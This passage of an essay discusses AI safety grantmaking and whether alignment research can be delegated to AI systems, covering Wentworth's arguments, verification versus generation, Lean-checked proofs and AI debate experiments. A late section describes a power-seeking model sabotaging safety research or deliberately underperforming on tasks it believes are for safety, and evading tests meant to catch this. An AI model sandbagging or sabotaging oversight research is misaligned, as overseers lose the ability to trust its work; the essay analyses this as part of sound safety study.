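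Marcus Abramovitch tried to measure the shortage. He extrapolated from earlier counts to about 1,400 full-time AI safety workers and assumed 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. At ten people per organisation, that is about three organisations per grantmaker. He thought a grantmaker could handle more, especially since many grants are renewals and many safety workers work at companies that don't need grants.

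A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the more relevant number was how many people could work on AI safety if somebody funded them. Abramovitch objected that by that standard the number is close to the whole human race, and the field could never have enough grantmakers. Another commenter compared the field with space technology, where specialists have to assess 75-page applications, and thought that AI safety had relatively few grantmakers. Funders elsewhere often deal with this by paying outside experts to review applications part-time.

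The case for more grantmakers therefore depends heavily on whether active grantmaking works. In one encouraging example, described by 80,000 Hours, two researchers were leaving a major AI lab with other job offers when Coefficient gave them seed funding, and they started a new organisation. One of Coefficient's grantmakers thinks this would probably not have happened if Coefficient had moved more slowly. This is some evidence that grantmakers can get projects started, but it doesn't show how good the projects are. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post wanted much more evidence before joining, because starting new projects is usually hard.

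Others asked why Coefficient didn't investigate less. A commenter who sounded like an insider thought that AI safety funders were already investigating less than they had a year earlier. Another pointed out that legal and administrative costs grow with the number of grants, even if the grants are small.

How many mistakes Coefficient should accept depends on how much harm a bad grant does. If it only wastes money, Coefficient should accept more mistakes, because leaving the money in an account for a year may be just as wasteful. If bad projects hide good ones, as in the leprechaun parable, it can be better not to spend the money. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that provoked a political backlash and weak research that discredited a promising approach. Neither they nor Wentworth estimates how common such harm is.

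### Technical knowledge or written criteria

Critics of AI safety grantmaking disagree about what is wrong with it. One diagnosis is that grantmakers lack a technical model of the alignment problem, so they can't tell whether a research plan would work on AI systems much more capable than today's. This follows from Wentworth's claim that a funder's understanding of the field is a key variable. The diagnosis implies that funders should hire strong researchers or let them choose the grants, and that a better application form would achieve little.

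Jason Green-Lowe, the former head of the Center for AI Policy, has a different diagnosis, which is that grantmakers lack written criteria and give applicants too little feedback to learn from. His center lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws and closed in 2025 after the main funders turned it down. He had spent five years helping to run competitions for homelessness funding, in which judges awarded points on a published scale. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for getting its clients health insurance. In its rejection email to the center, Open Philanthropy expressed doubts about the group's "political aptitudes" but included no scores or benchmarks.

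Green-Lowe has a stake in this, but people friendlier to the funders describe the process similarly. 80,000 Hours says that AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, scores applications from −5 to +5, but its evaluators have no shared criteria for assigning points.

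Written criteria would probably make decisions more consistent, much as structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones. Deciding what to award points for is harder. An inspector can count apartments, but Green-Lowe himself says that nobody knows what it would mean for an AI governance paper to succeed. Citations and meetings with officials are easy to count, but an applicant can produce more of both without making anyone safer. When one grantmaker raised this objection, Green-Lowe answered that funders could also score the quality of the meetings and overrule the total when it seemed wrong. But scoring quality requires the same judgment that the points were supposed to constrain.

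One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund suggested a common unit, the micro-doom, meaning a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01% would count as 100 micro-dooms. The manager later concluded that such estimates were too difficult to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to make qualitative guesses. Green-Lowe thinks a rough attempt would still be worthwhile, and that funders who can't estimate even the order of magnitude don't know enough to choose between individual projects.

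Funders could compare the two diagnoses by asking technical experts and ordinary grantmakers to rank the same batch of old applications, with and without a written scale. If the scale changed the rankings more than expertise did, that would support Green-Lowe's view that procedure matters. Funders could tell which rankings were better only for projects whose results have since become clear. Coefficient has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, so it may have enough such projects to try this.

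### Choosing the people who choose

A funder that can't judge research can hire someone who can, but then it has to judge the candidates. Coefficient extended the deadline for its 2026 hiring round because it had too few applications. It later emailed rejected candidates that it had received more than 1,500. One of them shared the email under Muehlhauser's post as evidence that the bottleneck didn't exist.

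An employer can have many applicants but few good ones. Suppose that 15 of the 1,500 applicants would make good grantmakers, and that Coefficient's test passes 90% of those and only 5% of the rest. About 14 good candidates and 74 unsuitable ones would pass. A cautious employer would then reject many people who could have done the job.

It is also unclear what Coefficient is looking for. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, had earlier said it needed relatively senior people, perhaps with six or more years of experience. Muehlhauser disagreed, saying his team had hired people straight out of university who soon directed a great deal of money. Hazell then explained that grantmakers don't have to be senior, but that many bright, committed applicants lack other important traits.

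According to the rejection email, successful candidates knew the field, proposed good projects and wrote a short assignment that showed careful reasoning about uncertainty and expected value. Coefficient's staff presumably judged those proposals and assignments. The test may therefore favour people who think like the current grantmakers, and the new grantmakers will probably share any blind spot the current ones have. This is Goldman's problem of the guru and his followers, though here the followers may agree for good reasons.

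One commenter suggested a less familiar check, which was to recruit people with a record of accurate forecasts, since anyone can compare a forecast with what happened. The commenter offered this as an intuition, and someone who predicts elections well might still judge founders poorly. Another suggestion was to let more people make very small grants and give bigger budgets to those who did well. Their grants would reveal more about their judgment than an essay would, but whoever ran the scheme would still have to decide which grants had turned out well.

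Several people asked why Coefficient didn't hire the runner-up. Muehlhauser answered that it sometimes does, but only if the runner-up clears its high bar, partly because managers' time is scarce. Coefficient could easily afford a more thorough test. Paying 50 finalists $10,000 each for a month's trial would cost $500,000, less than 2% of the $30 million that one new grantmaker might move. But experienced grantmakers would have to supervise the trials and assess the results. One commenter suggested hiring more managers, but Coefficient would then need a way to recognise good ones.

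## Handing alignment research to AI systems

Human alignment researchers are slow and scarce, so many people in the field hope that AI systems will do much of the research. A company that tries this is still a buyer of expert work, although it trains its expert instead of hiring one. Wentworth applied his argument to this plan in 2023, in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*

### The ignorant client

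Wentworth begins with a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. An expert tries to explain that nobody can draw them, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks that people who ask an AI to solve alignment would be in the client's position, because they don't know what they need or which requests make sense. Most proposals for automating the research try to make the AI a better expert, which doesn't help people work out what to ask for.

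A client without expertise may misread an AI's answer. In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it just proposed. The model produces whatever text would usually follow that question on the internet. A colleague inspects the model's internals and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone, so their boss trusts the answer, even though it was never a forecast. Wentworth expects at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment to spot this mistake, and he expects real mistakes to be subtler. The example fits the text predictors of the time better than today's models, which developers train to answer questions, but a model can also learn to give answers that please the questioner.

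Developers may also train the wrong expert, which is another case of Graham's design paradox. They often train a model by having people rate its answers and reinforcing the ones the raters prefer. If the raters can't tell expert writing on alignment from a fluent imitation, the training will reinforce both.

Engineers usually correct mistakes by seeing what breaks and fixing it. Wentworth's client can't do this, because the client doesn't know that anything has gone wrong.

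Wentworth considers whether better software could help. Pilots of one bomber kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land because its lever was identical to the one for the flaps. Adding a small rubber wheel to the landing gear lever solved the problem. But the designers had to know what mistake the pilots were making, and someone designing tools for alignment research would similarly need to understand the field.

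Wentworth's preferred remedy is for the client to learn more. A boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to question the model's answer, though still not very likely. He expects partial knowledge to help in general, which matters because he doubts that anyone will soon be a real expert on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. He advises researchers to study the hard parts of that problem instead of tricks that work only on weaker models.

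In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth thought there was a significant chance that AI systems would succeed at doing most alignment research, although he didn't expect it to work in most cases. This fits the weak reading of his argument, in which the chance of success rises with the buyer's knowledge.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

The main reply is that people can often judge work they couldn't have produced. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, gives an example in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. A person will struggle to find all the bugs in a large program written by an AI, but if a second AI points out a possible bug, the person can much more easily tell whether it is real.

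One commenter on Wentworth's 2023 post argued that most white-collar work depends on delegating tasks you couldn't do yourself. Tim Cook couldn't design every part of an iPhone, yet Apple makes iPhones. Another commenter pointed out that President Kennedy didn't need to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon. He could have offered a reward for the landing, much as Parliament did for a way to find longitude at sea.

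A reviewer in LessWrong's annual review took the reply further, arguing that if understanding a good idea were no easier than inventing it, people could not exchange ideas effectively. Someone who solved alignment would then be no better at convincing others than someone with a wrong solution. Human researchers would have this problem as much as AI systems, so a plan in which humans do all the research would fail too.

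Wentworth answered that human knowledge isn't fixed. He argued that researchers get better at judging alignment by working on it, whereas people who want to hand the problem over are usually trying to avoid studying it. A commenter who favoured automation replied that researchers should study alignment now, partly so that they can supervise AI systems later. The two sides largely agree about what researchers should do next, but disagree about the chance of success.

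Wentworth thinks delegating ordinary work mostly succeeds because the buyer could have done the job, is buying a standard product, or only needs to impress other non-experts. His uncle, who works in the septic business, hired someone to write an app for keeping track of customers, and the app worked badly. A commenter objected that you don't need to know programming to see that an app is slow. The uncle did see it, but he couldn't afford to keep paying developers until he found a good one. AI makes this search much cheaper, since a model can write twenty versions and the uncle can keep the fastest, but he still couldn't pick the most secure one.

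Wentworth thinks this question explains most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects people to delegate much of the work to AI. Wentworth believes that if he investigated almost any object in his house, he would find flaws he had never noticed but would have paid to avoid. Companies have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't see. Commenters replied that he should instead compare the object with one he could make himself. A fridge with hidden flaws still keeps food cold, and few buyers could build a better one. Delegation can therefore be worthwhile for fridges even if Wentworth is right about the flaws, but a hidden flaw in a method for controlling a powerful AI could do much more harm.

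### Programs that halt

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that people draw too broad a lesson from P versus NP, an open question in computer science about whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most experts think they can't. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this doesn't show how common such problems are.

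His counterexample is programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop running. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and stops, but no method of verification can determine for every program whether it halts.

This disproves the claim that verification is always easier than production, but the buyer doesn't have to accept an arbitrary program. If the program is too complicated to follow, the buyer can ask for one with no loops, or for a proof that it halts. The same is true of another commenter's example, in which a seller easily multiplies two large primes. A buyer who sees only the product will find it very hard to verify that it has exactly two prime factors, but the check is easy if the seller also hands over the primes.

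Wentworth replied that the difficulty comes from sellers who may be hiding something. Without a check that works against every trick such a seller could try, a buyer may accept a program that only looks simple. The commenter defending delegation answered that a second AI could point out the trick. In a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone explained them. Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, since people wouldn't notice the tricks that are hard to recognise. But in software, anyone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in.

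A third participant noticed a gap in the case for AI critics. Fixing every problem an AI points out doesn't show that no problems remain. Leike's principle makes it easier to confirm a bug, but a company deciding whether to release a powerful system needs to know whether any bugs remain undetected.

### Work that people can test

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) asks which parts of alignment research people can check when AI systems do it about as well as the best human experts. Human experts could judge this work much as they judge each other's. However, they usually have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good research, and they may not have such evidence about an AI.

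Carlsmith thinks people can best evaluate work that they can test by experiment or check with formal methods, such as mathematical proof. Much alignment research is experimental. For example, researchers can measure how often a model cheats, propose an explanation, and see whether it predicts the next experiment's result.

Other alignment research is conceptual, such as identifying ways that future systems could become dangerous and building the overall argument that a system is safe to use. People can often judge this work only by thinking and arguing, because no experiment can settle it yet. Carlsmith considers this a weak method, because disagreements in philosophy and politics tend to persist.

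He proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to improve how people judge conceptual work. AI researchers could run many experiments to test which supervision methods work, and study what happens inside models. In Nguyen's terms, they would be trying to connect a subtle field to an obvious one.

Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that the first stage doesn't need a major conceptual advance, but he accepts that the case for trusting an AI to do research will always be partly conceptual. Wentworth has less reason for optimism, because he thinks the worst dangers are where feedback is poorest.

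### Proofs that a machine can check

On 23 November 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard it is to compute certain polynomials. For the two-by-two matrix with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*),

determinant = *ad* − *bc*

permanent = *ad* + *bc*

In larger matrices, too, the two formulas differ only in their signs. Computers have a fast way to calculate the determinant, but nobody had found one for the permanent. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that calculating the permanent of an *n* × *n* matrix with additions and multiplications takes at least about

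2^(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

steps, for some positive constant *c*. Any fixed power *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* log *n*), which eventually falls behind, so no polynomial number of steps is enough.

According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's paper ran to 70 pages, with 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and no mathematician had yet checked it by hand. A buyer could still accept the proof without understanding it or trusting whoever wrote it, because Lean requires the author to write out every step in a formal language, and a program checks that each one follows by fixed rules. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that this checking certifies the proofs to a standard well above what journals normally demand.

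Machine checking can work even when experts can't follow the proof. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean certificate. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Lean lets a buyer verify a proof that nobody has explained yet, whereas the reply to Wentworth usually assumes that a buyer can understand a good idea once someone explains it.

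People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they wanted. A proof can be flawless but establish something else, for example because a definition is slightly wrong. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised research, warns that humans need to verify that the formal and informal statements match. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends further tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, partly because Lean itself has had a bug that affected its reliability. Checking proofs in Lean is still clearly valuable. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Three papers were later retracted, all because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

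A buyer also has to know what a theorem is good for. Computational Complexity explains that the new proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, does not nearly settle P ≠ NP, because ordinary computation may be much more powerful than the algebraic kind. Aaronson's confidence in P ≠ NP rose only from 95% to 96%. A client who wanted P ≠ NP solved might mistakenly think the new proof nearly settles it.

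The problem of the formal statement is much harder in alignment. Wentworth imagines an AI giving him a mathematical proof that a particular fridge is best for him according to his own long-term values. He couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right, because he doesn't understand those values well enough. Nobody has a formal statement of "this AI will do what its developers intend". Machine checking could still help with smaller pieces of alignment research, such as a theorem or a well-defined property of a program.

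### An expert that holds back

Experimental work should be the next easiest to check, unless the AI is working against the people checking its work. Carlsmith warns that a model seeking power might sabotage its research or deliberately do worse work than it could. Such a model could also distort the experiments people run to find out whether they can trust it.

Suppose a model solves 50% of ordinary coding tasks but only 40% of equally hard ones that it believes are for safety research.

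A buyer who tested the model only on ordinary tasks would expect more help than it would give. A single assignment wouldn't reveal the gap either, because the buyer would assume that a failed task was just hard. If the tasks were independent, a tester would need roughly 400 of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level.

The buyer wouldn't see this failure, even on tasks with clear right answers. A buyer who suspected it could give the model matched tasks that differ only in their stated purpose and compare the scores, although a model that detected the test could do equally well on both. The buyer would also have to think of the test in the first place, which is a point in favour of Wentworth's remedy.

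### Judges who know less than the debaters

One proposed way to check conceptual work is debate. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Proponents hope that an honest debater can expose a false argument more easily than a dishonest one can defend it.

In an early test, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked questions about stories that the judges couldn't read but the debating models could. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. When another AI model was the judge, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

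*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) tested a harder case, in which the judges already had strong opinions. People assessed factual claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two AI advisers argue or one adviser make a case. They were right about 70% of the time after a debate, roughly 10 percentage points more than with a single adviser. The gain was about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs but only 5 for sceptics. This difference fits Levy's worry that people judge experts by extending the trust they already have, although the sceptics did improve.

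In both experiments, the researchers could measure accuracy because they knew the right answers. Nobody has known answers against which to check a new theory of AI risk. Carlsmith suspects that a large team of untrained people would struggle to evaluate new string theory research even with AI systems debating it for them, and that experts might struggle similarly with superhuman research. He is more hopeful about research at the level of today's best experts, where the gap between judge and debater is smaller.

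A judge with 88% accuracy is still wrong on about one question in eight. Khan's judges could have done better by reading the story, and the nearest equivalent for someone judging alignment research is learning the field.
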